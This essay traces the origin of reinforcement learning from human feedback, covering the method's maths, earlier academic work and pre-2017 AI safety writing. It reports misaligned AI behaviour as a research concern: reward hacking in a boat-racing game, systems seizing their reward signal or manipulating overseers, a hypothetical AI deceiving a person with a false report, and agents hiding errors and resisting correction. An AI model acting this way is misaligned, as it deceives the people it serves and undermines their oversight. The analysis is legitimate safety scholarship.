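# The role of AI safety researchers in the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback

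## What learning from human feedback is, and what is disputed about its origin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare things the system has done and mark which they prefer. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and the system then learns to do what the network scores highly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

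When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, a slightly older family of models that follow written instructions (OpenAI, 2022). The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), traced the technique to experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, above all those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 project was a collaboration between the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI companies. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers, and Leike is also named in the acknowledgements for ChatGPT.

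People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI worked on a training method that, five years later, went into one of the best-known AI products in the world. People disagree about whether they saw earlier than others what would matter, or built a technique for one purpose that others found useful for a different one. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what it means to "originate" a method, and both parts are hard to follow without knowing how the method works.

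### Rewards, and why people stopped writing them by hand

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system observes its situation, acts, receives a number, and adjusts so that actions that brought high numbers become more likely. The part of the system that chooses actions is called the policy, and the rule that produces the number is called the reward function. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first its policy is random, so the heater turns on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. The system learns this rule without anyone writing it, but someone has to write the reward function.

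A reward is easy to specify for a thermostat, but it is unclear how to turn a robot's sensor readings into a number that measures how well it cleaned a table or scrambled an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues. A rough approximation can lead to reward hacking, which is scoring well on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a policy trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the policy steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but its average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

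One way round the problem is for people to show the system what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes expert demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. But this needs someone who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues observed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that it is also hard to get a system to outdo the person it learned from. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating, since many people who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one.

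Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, so asking a person to judge every action would take far too long. Instead, a neural network called a reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict which behaviour people would prefer. Its predictions then replace human judgements for the rest of the training.

### The three-stage recipe for language models

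A language model is first trained on a very large amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. At this stage, it continues text rather than answering questions. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The InstructGPT recipe turns such a model into an assistant in three stages.

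The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, called prompts, and the model trains further to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors did the labelling. This stage does not yet involve a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. A second network, called the reward model, learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts to score any answer, so that answers people preferred tend to score higher.

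The last stage is reinforcement learning, with the language model as the policy. The model receives a prompt (one of about 31,000 in this case, none with human labels), writes an answer, and gets the reward model's score as its reward. Proximal policy optimisation, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, then shifts the model towards answers that score well. The developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

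People rank, but the reward model has to produce numbers, and the bridge between the two is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry rule. It turns the scores of two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

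Training runs the formula in reverse: the choices are known and the scores are not. For each pair, the network incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. In the example, if the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it. After many thousands of pairs the scores come to reflect what this group of people tends to prefer. (It is this group and no other. Ouyang and colleagues were explicit that they had fitted their models to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.)

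A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and are bad. That is the boat in the lagoon again, with a learned reward in place of a hand-written one. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the model as it was before the reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

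where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average score, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes the texts the new policy writes, works out how many times more probable each has become than it was under the old model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. If an answer has become ten times more probable, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ set at 0.1 that answer has to earn an extra 0.23 points of score to be worth it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home.

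The 2017 method had the reward model, the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry rule, but not supervised fine-tuning or the KL penalty. Those two additions are useful because a language model can already write when this training begins, whereas the 2017 policies began by acting at random. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training after the initial one, and RLHF is now one component alongside newer ones, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

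### Four meanings of "originated"

People who say that safety researchers originated RLHF may mean that these researchers had the idea first, that they made it work at scale, that they foresaw it would matter, or that without them it would have come later or not at all. Someone can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a team might make a technique work without foreseeing its uses, or foresee them correctly but make it arrive only a few months sooner.

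Without qualification, the claim that AI safety researchers had the idea first is false. It can be checked mostly from publication dates, with some attention to what the older work involved (comparisons or numerical grades, real people or simulated ones, a separate reward model or direct changes to the policy). Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two academic groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged earlier work in the introduction to their 2017 paper: "This basic approach has been considered previously."

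Some of the confusion comes from the name. The earliest work that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for the term RLHF dates from 2021, and the 2017 paper, now a standard citation for RLHF, used the older vocabulary of preferences. Anyone who searches for the history under the new name will find the safety researchers first. Lambert describes RLHF as a combination of three older lines of work: theories of preference and utility, optimal control together with reinforcement learning, and deep learning. If that is right, it is doubtful that any one group originated the idea.

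"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, where policies are large neural networks, and to much more complex behaviour. Assessing that claim requires evidence of how hard the tasks were that earlier systems could manage, how much human time those systems needed, and whether anyone else was about to do the same. Credit for this work does not carry over to the move from games and simulated robots to language models, which needs to be checked separately. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that similar work on dialogue, translation and story generation had influenced the early language-model experiments.

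Foresight depends on what people believed before the outcome, so documents from that time are much better evidence than later recollections. The prediction also has to be specific enough that it could have been wrong. "Useful AI systems will need training on human judgements", "companies will sell systems trained this way" and "the method will break down once people can no longer judge the output" are three different forecasts, and a person might have got the last one right without ever considering the second. A forecast that the whole field shared shows no special insight. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that doing without a well-specified reward "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". This suggests the work would be useful beyond safety, but it is weak evidence of foresight because it is a single clause in an introduction about robots and games.

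The counterfactual claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else. Given the 2011 papers, it seems implausible that RLHF would never have been developed without them. It is easier to believe that it would have been developed later, but that claim is not very informative without an estimate of how much later. The researchers would deserve much more credit if the delay would have been five years rather than six months, or much more blame in the view of those who think RLHF sped up a dangerous technology.

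Any evidence must be indirect. It includes how close other groups were to developing RLHF and how readily they would have seen a reason to try. It also includes how much the reward model and reinforcement learning add to a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If imitating good answers accounts for most of what makes a chatbot useful, something like ChatGPT would probably have appeared at around the same time without RLHF.

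### Which work counts as safety-motivated

Each of these claims depends on who the safety researchers were and which of their work they did for safety. Job titles are a weak guide, since a member of a safety team can spend a year improving a product. Accounts written after ChatGPT are even weaker, because by then the participants had reputations to defend. A better test is to count work as safety-motivated if the researchers wrote at the time that preventing harm from advanced AI was a reason for doing it. Their stated reasons may be false or incomplete, but anyone can look them up.

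OpenAI and DeepMind both connected the 2017 project to AI safety. In its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI systems and promised more joint research on long-term AI safety. Writing for DeepMind in *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. The paper itself linked the problem to recent concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

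The test requires only that concern about harm from advanced AI be one reason for the work, so also wanting to apply machine learning to more tasks does not disqualify the paper. InstructGPT is less clear-cut. OpenAI's Alignment team ran the project, but Ouyang and colleagues opened their paper with the untruthful, toxic and unhelpful output of language models already in use, which is a more immediate concern than harm from advanced AI.

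The main dates are these:

- **2011:** Two academic groups independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- **June 2017:** The OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams publish their joint work on human preferences.
- **2019:** Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI apply the method to language models, for continuing text in a given style.
- **2020:** Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, apply it to summarising text.
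- **March 2022:** OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

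## Academic work on learning from people before 2017

By 2016, researchers in universities and company laboratories had developed most of the parts of RLHF. They wanted robots and dialogue systems to learn tasks for which nobody could write a good reward function, and the reasons they gave had little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Some inferred the reward from an expert's behaviour, while others used people's judgements, given as button presses, comparisons or ratings.

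### Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

In a 1998 conference paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested that solutions could serve as models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. He also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while a description of the expert's goal still applies.

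Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. They said it could be used for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from someone who has it, and for finding out what reward a natural system is maximising.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, such as the squares of a board. For each action $a$, a table $P_a$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expert's choice in every state is known. Because the action labels are arbitrary, that choice can be labeled $a_1$ in every state. The only unknown is $R$, the list of rewards for being in each state.

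Under the expert's policy, the long-run value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next. As an equation, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The expert's policy is optimal if $a_1$ always leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action $a$ leads to:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

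This has to hold in every state and for every alternative action. Usually a great many choices of $R$ satisfy it, and any of them could explain what the expert did.

Suppose a corridor has two cells, and the expert always moves to the right-hand cell or stays there. The condition then requires only that the reward on the right be at least as large as the reward on the left. Rewards of 0 on the left and 1 on the right fit the behaviour, as do 5 and 6, −100 and 3, or 0 and 0. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so the expert's is among the best. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore always a solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) pointed out.

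Ng and Russell needed some further rule for choosing among the candidates. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and they subtracted a penalty for large rewards:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s \Big[ Q(s, a_1) - \max_{a \neq a_1} Q(s, a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An upper limit on each reward stops the gap from growing without limit. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, solves this efficiently. In the corridor, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the solution is a reward of 1 on the right and −1 on the left. A large enough penalty reduces both to zero. In bigger worlds the penalty tends to leave nonzero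 rewards in only a few states, which makes the explanation simpler but not necessarily true. Ng and Russell described these rules as "natural heuristics".

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the ambiguity with an algorithm that may never recover the expert's real reward but produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert. Their example was driving, where it is difficult to specify how much weight each consideration should get. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features of the situation. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, adjusts the weights so that the expert scores higher than every policy found so far, and repeats. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers learned a reward over 24 features from an expert helicopter pilot, then used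 reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Safety researchers adopted inverse reinforcement learning as an existing tool. The stated motives for the 1998 and 2000 papers were robotics-style apprenticeship and the study of behaviour. Russell did not publicly take up the risks of advanced AI until the 2010s, and he co-wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which applied the older idea to those risks.

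It is less clear how much RLHF owes to inverse reinforcement learning. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related. They attributed this to a stable version of RLHF having emerged through engineering. The two also differ technically. An expert's demonstration is compatible with a reward of zero everywhere, but a strict preference for one attempt over another is not, because the preferred attempt must score higher.

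### Approval from a human trainer

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, asked people only for approval or disapproval. Trainers watched a simulation on a screen and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The system, TAMER, learned to predict the signal the trainer would give for each action in each situation, then took the action with the highest predicted signal.

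Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and nineteen trained it on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two steep hills to build up enough speed to reach the top. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Tetris moved slowly enough for trainers to judge individual moves, but Mountain Car required a new action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than people can react. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit or blame from each key press by a trainer over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

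After two practice runs, the trainers' Tetris systems cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The strongest automatic methods had learned nothing by that point, though after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the play further. In Mountain Car, TAMER beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five attempts, and the two then performed about equally well.

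Knox and Stone wanted to let people without technical training teach machines, and to avoid damaging trial and error. They wrote that an autonomous car should not learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians. This concern is about safety in the everyday sense, and would apply to a very simple machine.

Unlike RLHF, TAMER takes whichever action it predicts will earn the most immediate approval, without planning for later approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers a move's consequences when judging it. This works for placing a Tetris piece, but it is much harder to see how anyone could judge each word of an essay as it appears.

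Reward from a human trainer is among the oldest ideas in the field, so someone could object that there was nothing left to originate by 2009, let alone 2017. The history supports much of this objection. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a teacher could educate a "child machine" with rewards and punishments. Lambert and colleagues trace the notion of reward to psychologists' studies of animal learning, and date the engineering term "reinforcement learning" to the 1960s. Knox and Stone listed several more recent systems that learned from a person's signals. Two groups had used clicker training, a technique from animal training, to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs. Thomaz and Breazeal had people reward a learning agent in a virtual kitchen. Cobot, a program in the online world LambdaMOO, adapted its behaviour to feedback from many users.

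But Knox and Stone also distinguished TAMER from Cobot and the kitchen agent, which used the human signal directly as a reward. TAMER built a model of the trainer and could keep using it after the trainer had left. This difference is crucial to the later history because RLHF is practical only with a reward model standing in for the person. The objection therefore refutes any claim that safety researchers, or anyone else in this century, invented learning from human reward, but it does not show that learned reward models are equally old.

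### From approval to comparisons

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, in papers presented at the same conference in Athens. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), from the University of Paris-Sud, was the closer of the two to RLHF. It was motivated by swarm robotics, where a designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but not what reward for each robot would produce that behaviour. The designer cannot demonstrate the behaviour either, but can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

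The method runs in a loop. The robot carries out a policy, a person says whether the result is better than the best attempt so far, and the robot updates its model of the person's preferences and uses it to search for a better policy. To describe an attempt, the software groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time spent in each. The model gives every cluster a weight, and the score of an attempt is the weighted sum:

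$$J(u) = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_D u_D$$

where $u_k$ is the share of time in cluster $k$. The software then looks for the smallest weights that put the preferred attempt at least 1 point ahead in each comparison, with a penalty for comparisons that it cannot satisfy.

In an example with only two clusters, moving freely and pushing against a wall, attempt A spends 70% of its time moving freely and 30% pushing against the wall. Attempt B splits its time evenly, and the person prefers A. The smallest weights that put A a full point ahead are 2.5 for moving freely and −2.5 for pushing against the wall. They give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Each weight acts as a reward for time spent in that cluster. This scoring method is a forerunner of the reward model in RLHF. Both are fitted to comparisons, but this method requires a fixed margin between the scores, while RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry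 rule. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interacted.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to use less of the person's time. A few comparisons are consistent with many different sets of weights, and their algorithm uses this uncertainty to decide what to show the person next. For each candidate, it takes the candidate's score or the current best attempt's score, whichever is higher, and averages this over the sets of weights that fit the comparisons so far. A candidate gets a high average if it might be a large improvement, even if it might also be worse, because the person can always keep the old favourite.

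The two tests were Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets the dose of a drug over 12 months and has to balance tumour size against the drug's toxicity. On both problems the algorithm needed about 15 comparisons to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert demonstration. Christiano and colleagues later acknowledged that their 2017 algorithm followed the same basic approach.

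Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues wrote the other 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz et al., 2011), to widen the kinds of feedback that a system could learn from. From a given state, their method tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. It uses these rankings to learn how to rank actions in new states. The rankings came from simulations rather than people, and the method has no separate model that scores behaviour. In a 2012 journal article with Fürnkranz as first author, the same group developed the approach into a formal framework. The framework gave the field much of its vocabulary, but the method is less like RLHF than the Paris work is.

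Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare two short runs that began from the same state. Judging a short run is less work than judging a complete attempt, and the 2017 experiments also used short clips. However, Wilson and colleagues used the answers to learn a policy directly, without learning a reward. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind, calculated which policies were most probable given the expert's choices, and picked new pairs to narrow down the possibilities. They tested this on four benchmark problems, using simulated answers.

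### Rewards for conversation

Dialogue researchers came closest to what RLHF eventually did. They had been using reinforcement learning since at least 1999 to decide what a spoken dialogue system should do next. A reward for good conversation is even harder to write than one for cleaning a table. Unlike robotics researchers, they also regularly asked users to rate the system afterwards.

In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, from a laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, noted that inverse reinforcement learning treats every example as equally good, so it can't take into account that users liked one conversation and disliked another. Their method turned users' ratings of conversations into pairwise preferences, then estimated a reward function under which the preferred dialogues scored higher.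 It outperformed the established methods they compared it with. They also suggested that the learned reward could be used to evaluate dialogue systems automatically.

A related paper, *Learning to control listening-oriented dialogue using partially observable Markov decision processes* (2013), described work on a "listening agent" that would pay attention to people and satisfy their desire to talk and be heard, an aim that would also fit a modern chatbot. The researchers collected a large number of listening-oriented conversations, along with users' satisfaction ratings, and used this data to build the part of the system that controls the dialogue.

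The fullest example, *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by El Asri, Geist and colleagues, appeared in May 2016, about a year before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. It used 1,734 spoken dialogues between real users and a system that arranged appointments. Each user had a two-week calendar and had to find the one slot that suited both sides, then rated the dialogue from 1 to 10.

It would be simplest to hand the system the rating as a reward at the end of the dialogue. El Asri and colleagues explained why this fails: two dialogues can end in the same state with similar ratings although one took far longer. They treated the rating $v$ as the discounted sum of unseen rewards along the way,

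$$v \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, \theta^\top \phi(s_t)$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the dialogue at turn $t$ and $\theta$ contains the weights to be learned. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The result is a reward for every state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on it.

They trained the policy on simulated dialogues. A statistical model fitted to the real users' ratings predicted how people would have rated each simulated dialogue, based on its length, the number of speech-recognition failures, the recogniser's average confidence and how well the task had gone. With 1,500 scored dialogues, the learned policy had a predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a policy written by hand. The average dialogue was also shorter, at 4.8 turns instead of 6.5. But task completion, which measured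 how well the agreed slot suited both sides, was lower, at 0.79 instead of 0.88.

El Asri and colleagues considered this a better compromise, because dialogue length is known to strongly affect users' satisfaction. They may have been right, but it could also be a mild case of reward hacking, in which the policy gave up some task performance for a better predicted rating. Only new ratings from people could settle that, but the predicted ratings came from the statistical model.

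Even so, the sequence is recognisable as that of later RLHF: people rate conversations, a model learns to predict the ratings, the predictions yield a reward, and a policy trains on the reward. This weakens the idea that safety researchers were the first to see that human judgements could train a conversational system. The policy did much less than a language model, though, because it did not compose sentences. When it had understood the user, it chose among four moves: accept a slot, refuse it and propose another, or ask for confirmation in one of two ways.

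### Why the systems stayed small

The other projects were on a similar scale. The neural networks in the 2012 Paris experiments had 37 adjustable numbers for Mountain Car and 397 for the cancer problem. El Asri and colleagues compressed their dialogues into at most about 80 states. None of these methods was applied to anything as complex as the raw images of a video game, let alone open-ended text.

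A major obstacle was how to describe behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually relied on features that a designer had chosen, such as a car's speed, and TAMER learned weights for features of the Tetris board. Akrour and colleagues avoided expert features by clustering sensor readings, but they still needed two descriptions of each policy, one for running it and one for judging it. They had found that preferences were hard to learn from the network's parameters, because a tiny change in a parameter could completely alter the robot's behaviour. A weighted sum can work well once someone has reduced the behaviour to a few meaningful quantities, but it cannot extract those quantities from a screen full of pixels.

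There was also little evidence about learning from people. In both of the 2012 Paris tests, a formula replaced the human expert. In the cancer problem, the formula ranked treatments by the final sum of tumour size and toxicity, with lower sums better. The researchers said they used a formula to make the tests reproducible, which is fair, but a formula has a clear goal and avoids the inconsistency of people who get tired or change their minds. The tests showed that the algorithm could recover a simple goal from sound comparisons, but they gave much less evidence about whether ordinary people's judgements are good enough to train on.

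Some researchers did use feedback from real people. Knox and Stone used real trainers, and El Asri and colleagues started from real users' ratings. The Paris group later trained a small physical robot with a human expert, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. By 2014 the group was also modelling the expert's mistakes. It is therefore hard to argue that academics had overlooked real human feedback, but the tasks remained small.

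Timing is part of the explanation. Researchers did not show that a deep neural network could learn to play Atari games from the screen until 2013, so a group working in 2011 had no such policy to train. People outside the safety teams then began to use these tools for related problems. The Gradient cites work by Wulfmeier and colleagues in 2015, and by Finn, Levine and Abbeel in 2016, that brought neural networks into inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in control theory. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had already named large-scale robotics as their next step, and El Asri and colleagues also planned to move to larger systems.

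Several researchers already planned to scale up learning from people, so a long delay without the safety researchers seems less likely. The evidence is weaker for learning from comparisons in particular, because the neural-network projects of 2015 and 2016 learned from demonstrations and so still needed an expert who could perform the task.

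## What safety researchers wrote before the experiments

Unlike the roboticists, writers on AI safety came to the idea of learning from people by asking what a system far more capable than any person would do with a badly written goal. No such system existed, so nearly everything they published between 2011 and 2016 was argument rather than experiment.

### Goals too complex to write down

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and addresses in the computer's memory. Bostrom considered it "hopelessly out of reach" to write out human goals in full this way (quoted in Petersen, 2016, *Superintelligence as superethical*).

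Safety researchers also saw danger in simple goals. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training one system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. This design resembles the later pairing of a reward model with a policy. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) objected that the best way to satisfy such a recogniser would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. Hibbard had conceded the flaw by then, but he still wanted machines to learn human values statistically instead of following written rules (Hibbard, 2014). In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) also recommended learning from human values in detail.

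Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to make superintelligent machines safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper on 29 January. Soares compared learning values to learning to recognise cats in a video. Nobody can write a rule that picks out the cats, but a system can learn to recognise them from labelled examples, and perhaps a system could learn what people value from labelled outcomes.

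Daniel Dewey had already described how a machine might act while still unsure what to value. A reinforcement learner adds up rewards. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, instead had the machine consider many candidate utility functions, which are rules that give every outcome a number, and weight each by the chance that it is the right one. In the form that Bostrom adopted, the machine chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

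$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid w)\, U(w)$$

where $w$ is a way the world might turn out, $U$ is a candidate utility function, and $P(U \mid w)$ is the chance that $U$ is correct in that world.

Suppose a cleaning machine is uncertain whether its owner cares more about speed or quiet, and both are equally likely. A loud, fast method is worth 10 if the owner wants speed and 0 if the owner wants quiet, while a slow method is worth 6 either way. The fast method averages 5, so the machine chooses the slow one. Asking the owner first would raise the average from 6 to 8, because the machine would score 10 half the time and 6 the other half. If the machine instead gets evidence that raises the chance of "speed" to 80%, the fast method averages 8 and the machine chooses it.

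Bostrom admitted that the full calculation was "wildly computationally intractable". Petersen added that it pushes the problem back a step, because someone still has to specify what counts as evidence that a utility function is the right one.

These writers saw a risk in simply having people hand out rewards. Soares warned that a sufficiently intelligent system trained on a reward signal would behave as intended only until it could take control of the signal. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes from early February 2015 for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the worry with an owner who calls some actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat it as evidence about something else it values, so tricking the owner into repeating it would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter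 replied that the distinction would not hold in practice, because a machine that learns which actions lead to the label could equally well learn to coerce the person who gives it.

RLHF falls between the two: its reward model treats people's choices as clues, but its policy simply pursues a high score.

Soares described another problem with learning from what people observe. Suppose a person asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the person's life. Someone who trusted the report might prefer this outcome, although few people would if they knew the truth. A system might also find it easier to change what its operators want than to provide it.

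The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought all this was overblown. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, the reading group's notes for the previous week, he argued that understanding ethics as people now understand it was one of the easier problems in AI. He reasoned that a machine able to manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral, and he saw no technical reason why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested choosing a list of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not tamper with their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

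Soares's paper contains an answer to the first part of this. A system can know what someone intended without pursuing it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Davis and Soares could therefore agree that a capable AI would understand human morality but disagree about how hard it would be to make the AI act on it.

### Approval instead of goals

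Value learning still gives the machine a goal, even if an uncertain one. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed doing without it. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, described an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. In the version where the agent learns from examples, it works like this:

1. For each action it could take, the agent predicts how highly Hugh would rate that action if he considered it at length.
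2. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
3. Hugh sometimes enters a real rating, and the agent uses it to improve its predictions.

Knox and Stone's TAMER had chosen Tetris moves in much the same way five years earlier. In Christiano's proposal, though, the overseer, Hugh, does not actually rate most actions. He can therefore oversee many agents at once, and an agent can predict what he would conclude after hours of thought, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

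The agent acts only on what looks good both to it and to Hugh, its overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. A chess program overseen by a beginner would play only moves that the beginner could recognise as good. Christiano therefore wanted to strengthen both together. A simple agent would start with a simple overseer, then help oversee a more capable successor, either by advising the overseer or by serving as the overseer itself, and so on with each successor.

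Christiano expected approval-direction to be more forgiving of mistakes than giving a machine a goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An approval-directed agent would accept correction, provided that Hugh, the person rating its actions, approved of being able to correct it. If Hugh were apathetic and rated carelessly, Christiano thought, the agent would be half-hearted rather than hostile, and someone would soon notice.

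How Hugh assigns his ratings still matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the detour's expected rating is slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur takes it. Christiano also proposed that Hugh lower the rating for crossing unless Arthur knew that the bridge was safe.

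The essay lists three main concerns. Christiano was unsure whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether examples alone could teach it what approval means. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought it mattered more whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could avoid developing its own goals internally. He also saw that the overseer, Hugh, might give high ratings to actions he did not understand, and that an agent maximising approval might find and take those actions. He hoped to prevent this by having Hugh judge the agent's internal reasoning too, but had not fully worked out how.

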